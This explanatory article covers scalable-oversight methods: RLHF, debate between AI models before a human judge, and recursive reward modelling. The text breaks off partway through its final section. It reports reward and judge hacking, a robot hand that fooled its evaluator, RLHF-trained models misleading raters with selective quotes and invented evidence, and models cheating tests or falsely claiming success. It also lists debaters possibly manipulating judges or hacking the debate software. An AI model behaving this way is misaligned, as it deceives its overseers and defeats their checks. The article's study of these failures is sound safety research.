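# Debate and Recursive Reward Modelling: Using AI Systems to Help Humans Judge Other AI Systems

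## The supervision problem and the training methods of 2018

Debate and recursive reward modelling are methods of scalable oversight, which means giving accurate feedback to AI systems on work their overseers cannot reliably judge alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), from the AI company OpenAI, proposed having two models argue against each other before a human judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed training a series of models in which each one helps a person evaluate the next. Such methods are needed because of a weakness in the way developers train models on human ratings.

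### Learning from ratings

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model does something and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But most useful work has no score, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-run business or a good reply to an email.

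*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) got the reward from people instead. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, and a second model learned to predict those choices. Its predictions served as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand and got a clumsier flip. The method depends on people being able to recognise good behaviour that they would find hard to specify.

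The same procedure applied to language models is the best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. They began with a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, and then worked in three steps:

1. Paid labellers read a post and two summaries of it, and chose the better summary. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.
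2. The researchers trained a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. Training fits these numbers to the labellers' choices, so that the predicted chance of a labeller preferring summary A to summary B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores one point higher than B, the prediction is 73%. With a lead of three points it is 95%.
3. The language model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards higher scores.

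The third step includes a penalty for moving too far from the language model's earlier behaviour. The reward for a summary is r − β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to that summary and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. If a summary has become a hundred times more likely, its reward is reduced by about 4.6β. The reward model was trained only on summaries of a certain sort, so its scores for very different text are unreliable, and the penalty keeps the language model's summaries similar to the ones the reward model was trained on.

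One model trained this way had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

### What the rater misses

A reward model imperfectly predicts the preferences of the people whose judgements it is trained on. When Stiennon and colleagues relaxed the limit on how strongly training optimised the score, labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

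Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for using up cleaning supplies, it may pour bleach down the drain. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, later gave a formal definition, under which a stand-in reward is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that, across the set of all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. The theorem does not show whether a given training run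 will find the bad behaviour.

Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that has learned its labellers' judgements inaccurately, but they help much less when the labellers are wrong. Suppose a labeller skims a long post and misses that one summary gets the story backwards. That summary wins the comparison, the reward model learns to score similar summaries highly, and reinforcement learning produces more of them. Summaries with obvious mistakes keep losing. After enough rounds, the mistakes that remain are the ones labellers don't notice, even if neither the labellers nor the model intended this. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the errors of a judge, whether the judge is a person or another model.

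In 2017, OpenAI saw a small case of a system misleading its evaluator. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the object and the camera, so it looked to the evaluator as if it was grasping the object. Because the researchers could tell what the hand was doing, they were able to fix the problem by drawing thick lines into the scene to make depth visible.

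Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect with real raters. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training against a reward model trained on human ratings of such arguments, the model was hardly more accurate, but raters approved its answers 6 percentage points more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned habits such as quoting selectively and inventing evidence.

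A programming task had a similar result. A pilot had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Raters then had ten minutes per program and could run it themselves. Approval rose by 14.3 points with almost no gain in correctness, and the raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The models were small, and the raters mainly lacked time. Nobody reads 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, and the answer key came from people who read without a time limit. The study is therefore most relevant to the problem that Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight in 2016. They imagined a user who could judge an office-cleaning robot properly after a few hours of inspection, but could not spare those hours for every training example. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used the term for supervising systems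 that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes their definition. That problem is harder because giving the supervisors more time would not be enough to solve it.

### Checking and producing

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, which is a reason to think the harder problem has a solution. Most readers, for example, can tell a dull novel from a good one without being able to write either. If the assumption holds generally, a person can train a model to do things the person could never do.

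Judging an answer is not always easier than finding it. Leike and colleagues note that when the answer to a hard question is only yes or no, the two take equal work. They expect judging to be easier again once the model must also explain its answer. They also list tasks that an unaided rater cannot judge for other reasons. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network is too complex, and a new gene released into an ecosystem may take years to show its effects. Even a summary can be hard to check. A rater can look up a doubtful sentence in the original, but she has to read the whole original to be sure that nothing important is missing.

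Some judgements are hard even for experts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when people make systematic errors in judging them. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying ether for which they had no good evidence.

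Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, has exact counterparts to producing and checking, and both 2018 proposals rely on them. The theory treats a computation as feasible if it runs in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

- P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether a number is prime is one.
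- NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a computer has 44,850 pairs to look up, which is quick. To find such a group, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.
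- PSPACE limits memory and leaves time free. It is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go, with a cap on the number of turns, belongs here. A program can follow one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but a winning move has to survive every possible reply, and the replies are far too many to list for a checker.

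Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues compare P to questions a person can answer directly and NP to answers a person can check. They place debate at the level of PSPACE if both sides play perfectly.

On December 3, 2026, Fortnow called the question of whether P and NP differ the biggest open problem in mathematics. Most researchers believe that they differ, and Leike and colleagues cite this belief to support their assumption. The support is fairly weak, because the classes describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with problem size, and their definitions assume a checker that never makes a mistake. A proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether a tired labeller can spot a false sentence. Irving and colleagues describe their own complexity arguments only as analogies.

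### Iterated amplification and self-play

Both proposals refer to a third method, iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested on small problems. For example, a person might be asked what could go wrong in building a design described in a hundred-page document. The document is too much for one person to absorb, so she puts subquestions to copies of the current model, such as which parts depend on a single supplier or which have never run under load. She combines the subanswers into an overall answer, and the model is trained to give that answer directly, without subquestions. At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what she can answer alone. Once it has learned those easy answers, she can break a slightly harder question into easy ones, and the model learns the harder answer too. As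 this repeats, the person working with several copies of the model stays slightly more capable than the model alone, and the model keeps learning from her answers. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and it generates the training examples. If everything goes well, the final model's answers approximate those that an enormous team of people like her would have given.

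The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned them almost as fast as when it was trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results give no evidence on whether people can split interesting real questions into useful parts.

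Debate also borrows self-play from game-playing programs. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way, starting from little more than the rules. These games are zero-sum, so one side wins exactly what the other loses. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick at random with equal chances. Self-play does not always reach equilibrium. A learner that only trains to beat its last version can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back indefinitely. The theory of debate describes play at equilibrium, and experiments are needed to test whether training gets close to one.

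### When the rater is also a model

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers now use models for part of the rating. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with an AI judge supplying the feedback. In an early version, Constitutional AI (2022), a model judges outputs against a written list of principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits it with showing that such principles can partly replace continuous human judgement.

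An AI judge is cheap and does not get tired, which helps with the shortage of human hours, but it has errors of its own that training can exploit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which are meant to score answers as a person would, on pairs of answers built to isolate one known bias at a time. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of the evaluations. The rate is probably lower on everyday answers because these pairs targeted weak spots, but reinforcement learning pushes the model being trained toward answers that exploit such weak spots.

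Models now do work that is too long for the ten-minute check, including open-ended research and software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, expect training on reviewers' approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. They also collect figures on cruder failures by models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew in advance that no honest solution existed. Someone reviewing ordinary work does not have that advantage. Yet in October 2026 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

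## Debate before a human judge, proposed in May 2018

Geoffrey Irving, the debate paper's lead author, started from iterated amplification and a worry about explanations. If a person cannot follow a model's answer, developers can train a second model to explain it. But the explanation may be just as hard to follow, so they would need a third model to explain it, and Irving could see no end to the series. He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo suggested a solution. If the second model looks for flaws in the answer, and the third looks for flaws in that criticism, the series becomes a zero-sum game between two sides. DeepMind had just shown with AlphaGo how strong a program could become by training on such a game.

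### The rules

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of the game in five rules:

1. Two debaters, both AI models, see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

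The judge also needs an instruction for choosing the winner, such as to pick the debater that told her the most useful true thing.

During training, the judge's verdict serves as the reward. People don't have time to judge every debate, so a reward model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most of the debates for them. The reward model can be weaker than the debaters, as long as judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. A single network can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the rest of the debate, because the model has learned to open with answers it can defend. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that for an important question, the user could have the model play a thousand debates first, or could judge a few personally to learn the reasons for the answer.

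Some questions involve more material than anyone could read, such as the whole internet, and some answers run to hundreds of pages. In these cases, the debaters show the judge small pieces. Irving's example was a 300-page book with one malicious argument in the middle. The opposing debater can win by pointing to that passage, so the judge doesn't have to read the rest. But the pieces must be genuine. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge cannot see the coin.

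The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true for some kinds of question and false for others. Where it is true, they hope that both debaters, at every equilibrium, will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play can get close to an equilibrium and stay there. Finally, they hope that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures, since developers would be less likely to use debate if it produced much weaker models. None of these hopes follows from the central claim alone; for example, a debater can still win with an easily refuted lie if its opponent has stopped checking for it.

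### Alaska or Bali

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge does not decide when to stop, because she may feel certain too early. She could have been sure of Bali after the opening answers because she had forgotten about her passport, then sure of Alaska after Alice's next statement because she didn't know about the expedited service.

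This debate leaves out most of what one could say about the two places, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. The full case for an answer is a tree that branches at every statement into all the possible replies. If every statement has ten sensible replies, there are a million possible sequences of six replies, and the judge sees only one. That sequence is informative because each debater chose the replies most likely to win. If Bob's best objection to Alaska fails, his weaker objections would have failed too, so the judge doesn't need to hear them.

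The same reasoning applies to Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But she can ask a second copy of the program for its best countermove, ask the first copy to reply, and continue until the game ends. Then she only has to count the score. Although the value of the original move depends on every possible continuation, one game between strong players is good evidence of it.

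The outcome of a debate is poor evidence of the truth when the players are weak. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a debate about whether black swans exist. If there is exactly one in the world and Alice says there are none, Bob can win only by finding it. If he can't, the judge hears no objection and accepts a false answer. Debates between people soon ran into a similar problem when neither side could find the faulty step in a long argument.

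Because the debate follows a single branch, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. In human debating competitions, a team loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Judges may therefore find this rule hard to apply. For example, if Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, Bob should lose, but the judge may still believe the moving one.

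Debaters cannot switch answers either. If Alice responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Gordon Worley's *Thoughts on AI safety via debate* (2018) criticises this rule because it stops a debater from giving a better answer than the two already proposed. The rule does have this effect in any single debate, but over many rounds of training, a debater that keeps losing with Alaska should learn to open with Hawaii. Irving and colleagues are interested in the answers that debaters give after such training.

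### What an error-free judge could decide

To estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with H, a program that runs in polynomial time and never makes a mistake. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Take a question q with a yes-or-no answer, where Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The questions that H can settle depend on how many statements it hears:

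- **No statements.** H answers q by itself. These questions make up the class P.
- **One statement.** Alice offers evidence x, and H checks it. The answer is yes if some x passes the check, which mathematicians write as ∃x H(q, x). This is NP. For the question about 300 mutual friends on Facebook, x is the list of names.
- **Two statements.** Bob may respond to x with y. The answer is yes if Alice has an x that passes whatever Bob says, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Imagine asking whether any lock of a certain size can resist every key in an enormous set. Alice presents a lock, Bob presents a key, and H tries the key in the lock. The name of this class is Σ₂P.
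- **A fixed number of statements, n.** The formula alternates between "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀) n times. Each value of n gives one level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.
- **A number of statements that grows polynomially with the size of the question.** This gives PSPACE.

The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial-length debate for which optimal play produces the right answer. The short proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem is equivalent to a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for all". If Alice moves at each "there is" and Bob at each "for all", the formula is a debate.

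Nobody has proved that hearing more statements makes the judge more powerful. Even H checking one statement is more powerful than H answering alone only if P and NP differ, and Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, told readers not to expect AI to settle that question soon.

Counting primes shows how a debate can shrink a question. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks she has miscounted. She then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number remains.

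| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half that Bob picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge never sees the true counts. It checks that each pair of Alice's numbers adds up to the count she gave before (4 + 3 = 7, then 1 + 2 = 3, and so on), and at the end it tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have avoided it, because when a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. If she had said six at the start, she could have given the true count every time, and Bob would have had no false half to pick.

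Doubling the range adds only one round. There are more than 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits, and a debate about how many of them are prime takes 100 rounds. The fastest method Irving and colleagues knew of for calculating the count directly would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion. The debaters still have to do that calculation, because Bob cannot pick out the false half unless he knows the true counts.

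Debaters can also use halving to check a long computation. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for as many as 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it must stop or repeat itself. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out.

Irving and colleagues do not expect practical models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem does answer the objection that a weak judge can only supervise debaters on questions slightly beyond its own ability. It leaves open whether a person, who makes mistakes, resembles H closely enough for the result to apply.

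### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so the researchers tried the game on images. The debaters also needed some advantage over the judge, and the researchers gave them extra information rather than greater ability. Many later experiments use this set-up, which researchers call information asymmetry.

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained one judge on six pixels per image, picked at random from the non-black pixels that form the digit, and it recognised 59.4% of digits. Another judge, trained on four pixels, recognised 48.2%. They kept both judges fixed during the debates, because training them alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels, and debate is meant to work without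 them.

Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false digit, which it named before the first move. They took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen six (or four). The judge then compared its scores for the two disputed digits, ignoring the other eight, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the false digit could choose pixels that made a 5 look like a 6.

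The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with trained models. This method plays out many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. For every move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to determine who would win each one. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and if any lie succeeded, the liar won that image. Because the search was noisy, they averaged three runs for each lie.

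| Pixels | Accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in a debate where one debater was committed to lying. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. These gains came even though the liar chose half of the pixels. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and colleagues explain that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the true digit than pixels that convincingly show a false one.

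Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. In games without this rule, the judge chose among all ten digits and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. Accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. If the liar has committed to an 8, the honest debater only needs to show where the image differs from an 8. Without that commitment, the liar can switch to a 3 halfway through, so the honest debater has to rule out nine digits with the same few pixels. The ban on switching to Hawaii serves the same purpose in the holiday debate.

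The debater that moved second had an advantage. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first, barely more than the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Commitment cut the difference to about three percentage points. For debates in words, Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at the same time, or holding every debate twice with the order reversed.

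Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. This is probably because they could reveal only non-black pixels, while the best evidence against an 8 is often a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

The honest debater clearly had the advantage in this game, but neither player could fake evidence and both could consult the judge before every move. The result is not evidence about whether people can judge arguments or whether models can learn to make honest ones.

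### Cats, dogs and quantum computers

People at OpenAI played a richer version among themselves. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. They can say whatever they like and draw rectangles to show the judge where things are, and each may reveal one pixel during the debate. Alice might truthfully say that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob answers that the animal is a dog playing in grass, and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details until he misdescribes a pixel, which Alice then reveals. The judge can learn a lot from a single pixel, because a debater who doesn't use it to contradict a claim about a colour has in effect accepted the claim.

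The honest player usually won, though Irving and colleagues published no win rates. They generally limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. The method suits some disagreements better than others. Two players can agree about the colour of every pixel in a dark patch and still disagree about whether it is a nose or chest fur, and revealing a pixel won't help resolve that.

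Irving later took the honest side in a debate about whether quantum computers can quickly solve every problem in NP. The judge had some background but did not know the field. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that a liar can't simply misstate what NP is, because the honest debater can send the judge to Wikipedia. If the liar claims that quantum computers can solve all of NP, the honest debater can demand the algorithm. The liar then has to make one up, and the debate can narrow to some algebra that the judge can check. In the actual debate, however, the judge misunderstood early on how Irving had framed the question, and nobody corrected the mistake because the judge spoke very little. This made Irving's case look harder to make than it was. He concluded that judges should perhaps talk to the debaters more, although debaters who know more about a judge can also find more weaknesses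 to exploit.

### Grounds for optimism

If a question is too hard to settle within the debate's limit, either debater may say so, and the judge should reward a debater that argues this successfully. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about who wins a long board game, in which the debaters may play only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will last too long for anyone to tell. They then play it, with Bob trying to win fast and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she was right. Judges must not accept claims of ignorance too easily, or they would become the best answer to every question. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might miss cases where a debater does so wrongly and its opponent cannot show that a better answer exists.

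The experiments forced one player to argue for a falsehood, but in the proposed game both debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the truth. In *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*, Worley was not convinced that this removes the incentive to lie, because it depends on judges punishing lies, and he saw no compelling argument that they could do so reliably. Since only winning counts, a lie may also be the best gamble for a debater that is behind. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores to make such gambles less attractive. They also consider letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

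Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked what a debate would look like if both models gave the same answer. Irving replied that once both models open with the same true answer, the rest of the debate doesn't matter. He thought it more important to find out whether debaters would also settle on the same slightly wrong answer.

An opponent can also help by raising something the judge would never have thought of. Irving mentioned employers who mark down applicants with black-sounding names, and a debater could tell such an employer to ignore the name and look at the applicant's experience. Self-play also helps with training, because both debaters start out weak, so each has a beatable opponent from the beginning. In his conversation with the Future of Life Institute, Irving added that the game has exactly two players with opposed interests, and researchers have much better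 algorithms for such games than for games with many players or partly shared interests.

### Worries

Irving and colleagues give even more space to the ways debate could fail:

- Judges may side with what they already believe, whatever the debaters say.
- Judges may be unable to follow a debate about unfamiliar concepts, even if each step is simple.
- Honesty may not win when the truth depends on weighing many different pieces of evidence.
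- Debating may demand more of a model than answering does, leaving debaters weaker than models trained in other ways.
- Real debaters will play imperfectly, and imperfect play may not be honest.
- Training may go in cycles, with lies returning whenever the debaters forget how to refute them.
- Each new statement may swing the judge to the other side, so that the debate never settles.
- A debater may manipulate the judge, or break into the software that runs the debate.
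- In a simulation with random events, a debater may choose events that are each plausible but together produce a wildly improbable result.
- Training models to be convincing may teach them to deceive.

To show how debate could handle concepts the judge doesn't know, Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge knows hardly any of the terms. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't switch to attacking one statement after another, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues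 expect this example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't, and the opponent might miss it.

Statistics are awkward for a different reason. To defend a figure for the average height of everyone in the world, Alice would have to split humanity into halves again and again, as she did with the primes. Irving told the Future of Life Institute about a shortcut, which is to pick one person at random and penalise Alice by the square of the difference between that person's height and her figure. If her figure is c and the true average is μ, her expected penalty is the variance of people's heights plus (c − μ)². She cannot affect the variance, so her best move is to state the true average. Irving had some ideas but no solution for a forecast of rain based on intuition from past weather.

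When an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues would have debaters state their confidence in each one, so that an opponent can attack only the overstated points. Dai pointed out that an honest debater with limited time will overstate some points and understate others. Her opponent can choose half of her points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the one she overstated most. Answers that depend on several weak pieces of evidence would therefore lose more often than they should.

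Dai also found a conflict between protecting the judge from manipulation and the theorem. Irving and colleagues doubt that one short sentence could manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous, so they would keep statements short and rely on the opponent to warn the judge. But the theorem assumes that statements can get longer as questions get bigger. If statements stay short, a debate about a novel or a large program needs an impractical number of them. If developers limit the number too, models will favour answers that they can defend briefly. A model asked to write software would make it small and fast, which is easy to demonstrate, and neglect good design, which takes longer to explain. Irving agreed that this bias exists, but said one could equally call it a bias towards answers people can be confident of. Dai also doubted that warnings would protect the judge, because the opponent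 would have to recognise an attempt at manipulation and get the judge to understand it before it worked.

Academics cautiously welcomed the proposal in MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?*. Iyad Rahwan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that two models might argue in circles and pointed out that no AI system could yet argue in natural language, though systems now can. Ariel Procaccia, of Carnegie Mellon University, found debate "potentially useful" but thought models might need a good grasp of human values before they could argue about them in a way that a person can understand.

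Irving had a related concern that the reward model standing in for the human judge might need human-level judgement before the debaters could learn anything from it. Developers would then have to align that model first, by some other method. He told the Future of Life Institute that he hoped judging would require less, since checking whether one statement fits with the next is easier than working through a long chain of reasoning, but he considered the problem unresolved.

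## Recursive reward modelling, proposed in November 2018

In debate, the reward model mainly saves the human judge time. It is more central to the proposal that Leike and colleagues published six months later. There, the reward model learns what the user wants, and a second model, called the agent, learns how to achieve it.

This division allows the agent to find solutions that the user would never have thought of. AlphaGo's 37th move in a famous game was one that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in the program's favour. A model that only copies people is unlikely to play such a move, but one trained on outcomes can, because the user only has to recognise a win, not know which moves led to it. The same freedom lets the agent find solutions the user would hate, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator.

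Leike and colleagues consider one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. They describe the proposal as a direction for research and stress that it may not succeed.

### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, even though the concepts involved are vague. Machine learning can handle some vague concepts too. Nobody can write down exactly what distinguishes a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, but a network can learn the difference from labelled examples.

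Wei Dai raised a difficulty with this when Vika (2018) announced the paper on the web forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*. A user judges reliably only in situations fairly similar to those she knows, and a very capable agent might change her surroundings until they were very different. Jan Leike replied that the problem was important but beyond the paper's scope. Dai doubted that it could be separated so neatly. A user might have sensible preferences about familiar situations and more or less random ones about everything else. An agent that faithfully pursued the random ones would count as aligned under a naive definition, but few people would be happy with that. The objection is particularly relevant to the later agents in the series, because they do the work that the user knows least about.

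The second assumption is that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. Ordinary reward modelling relies on this only once, but the recursive version relies on it at every level, so each agent's job must be simpler and narrower than the job of the agent it helps to evaluate.

### One agent helps to judge the next

The procedure is as follows:

1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling on a job whose results she can judge herself. The job is to help evaluate the work of a second agent.
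2. A₂ attempts a harder task. A₁ helps the user to evaluate the results, and she gives her feedback.
3. A reward model learns to predict this assisted feedback, and A₂ trains to score highly on it.
4. The pattern repeats, so that at step k, agent A₍k−1₎ helps the user to evaluate A₍k₎.

An agent might help by finding relevant facts, summarising large amounts of data, interpreting the next agent's internal workings, or solving a small problem that the user has split off. Leike and colleagues describe the agents as separate and trained in sequence because this is easier to follow, but they expect that training them all together may work better in practice. The agents might even be copies of one model in different roles.

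Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft from beginning to end would be slow and expensive, so the user gets help with four things:

- A plot helper summarises the storyline.
- A language helper checks spelling and grammar.
- A character helper summarises how the characters develop.
- A prose helper assesses how well the writing flows.

The user reads the reports, perhaps looks up a few passages, and rates the novel. The helpers are easier to train than the author because each one covers a single aspect of the book, writes far less text, and does a job most educated people could do. The plot helper is still not easy to train, because it is hard to check a summary for omissions. It may need helpers of its own to write single-chapter summaries that the user can check.

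In the second example, an agent runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper. A reviewing agent checks that the experiments were done properly and reported accurately, and assesses whether the paper is clear, interesting and new. Leike and colleagues point out that writing a brilliant paper takes expertise and hard work, while scientists routinely assess one another's papers. Peer review is an encouraging precedent for judging clarity and novelty, but less so for checking the experiments, because human reviewers usually see only the paper. The reviewing agent would also need the experimental records.

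Leike and colleagues also compare the series of agents to a company in which every manager, with help from other teams, evaluates the people below and adjusts their salaries. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and gives the chief executive instructions. As the company grows, the user does a smaller share of the work and gives less detailed feedback. If all the employees are very good at their jobs, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve or even evaluate quickly.

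Real companies also have office politics. Christiano and colleagues expected less of this from a team of copies in iterated amplification, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem in front of it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a greater risk in recursive reward modelling, where agents can learn long-term strategies and may compete for influence over the final result if they come to care about it in different ways.

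### Alternating quantifiers

Leike and colleagues borrow debate's formulas with alternating quantifiers. Without a helper, the formula is ∃x φ(x), where x is the agent's solution and φ is the user's check. Adding a helper adds a second quantifier, giving ∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

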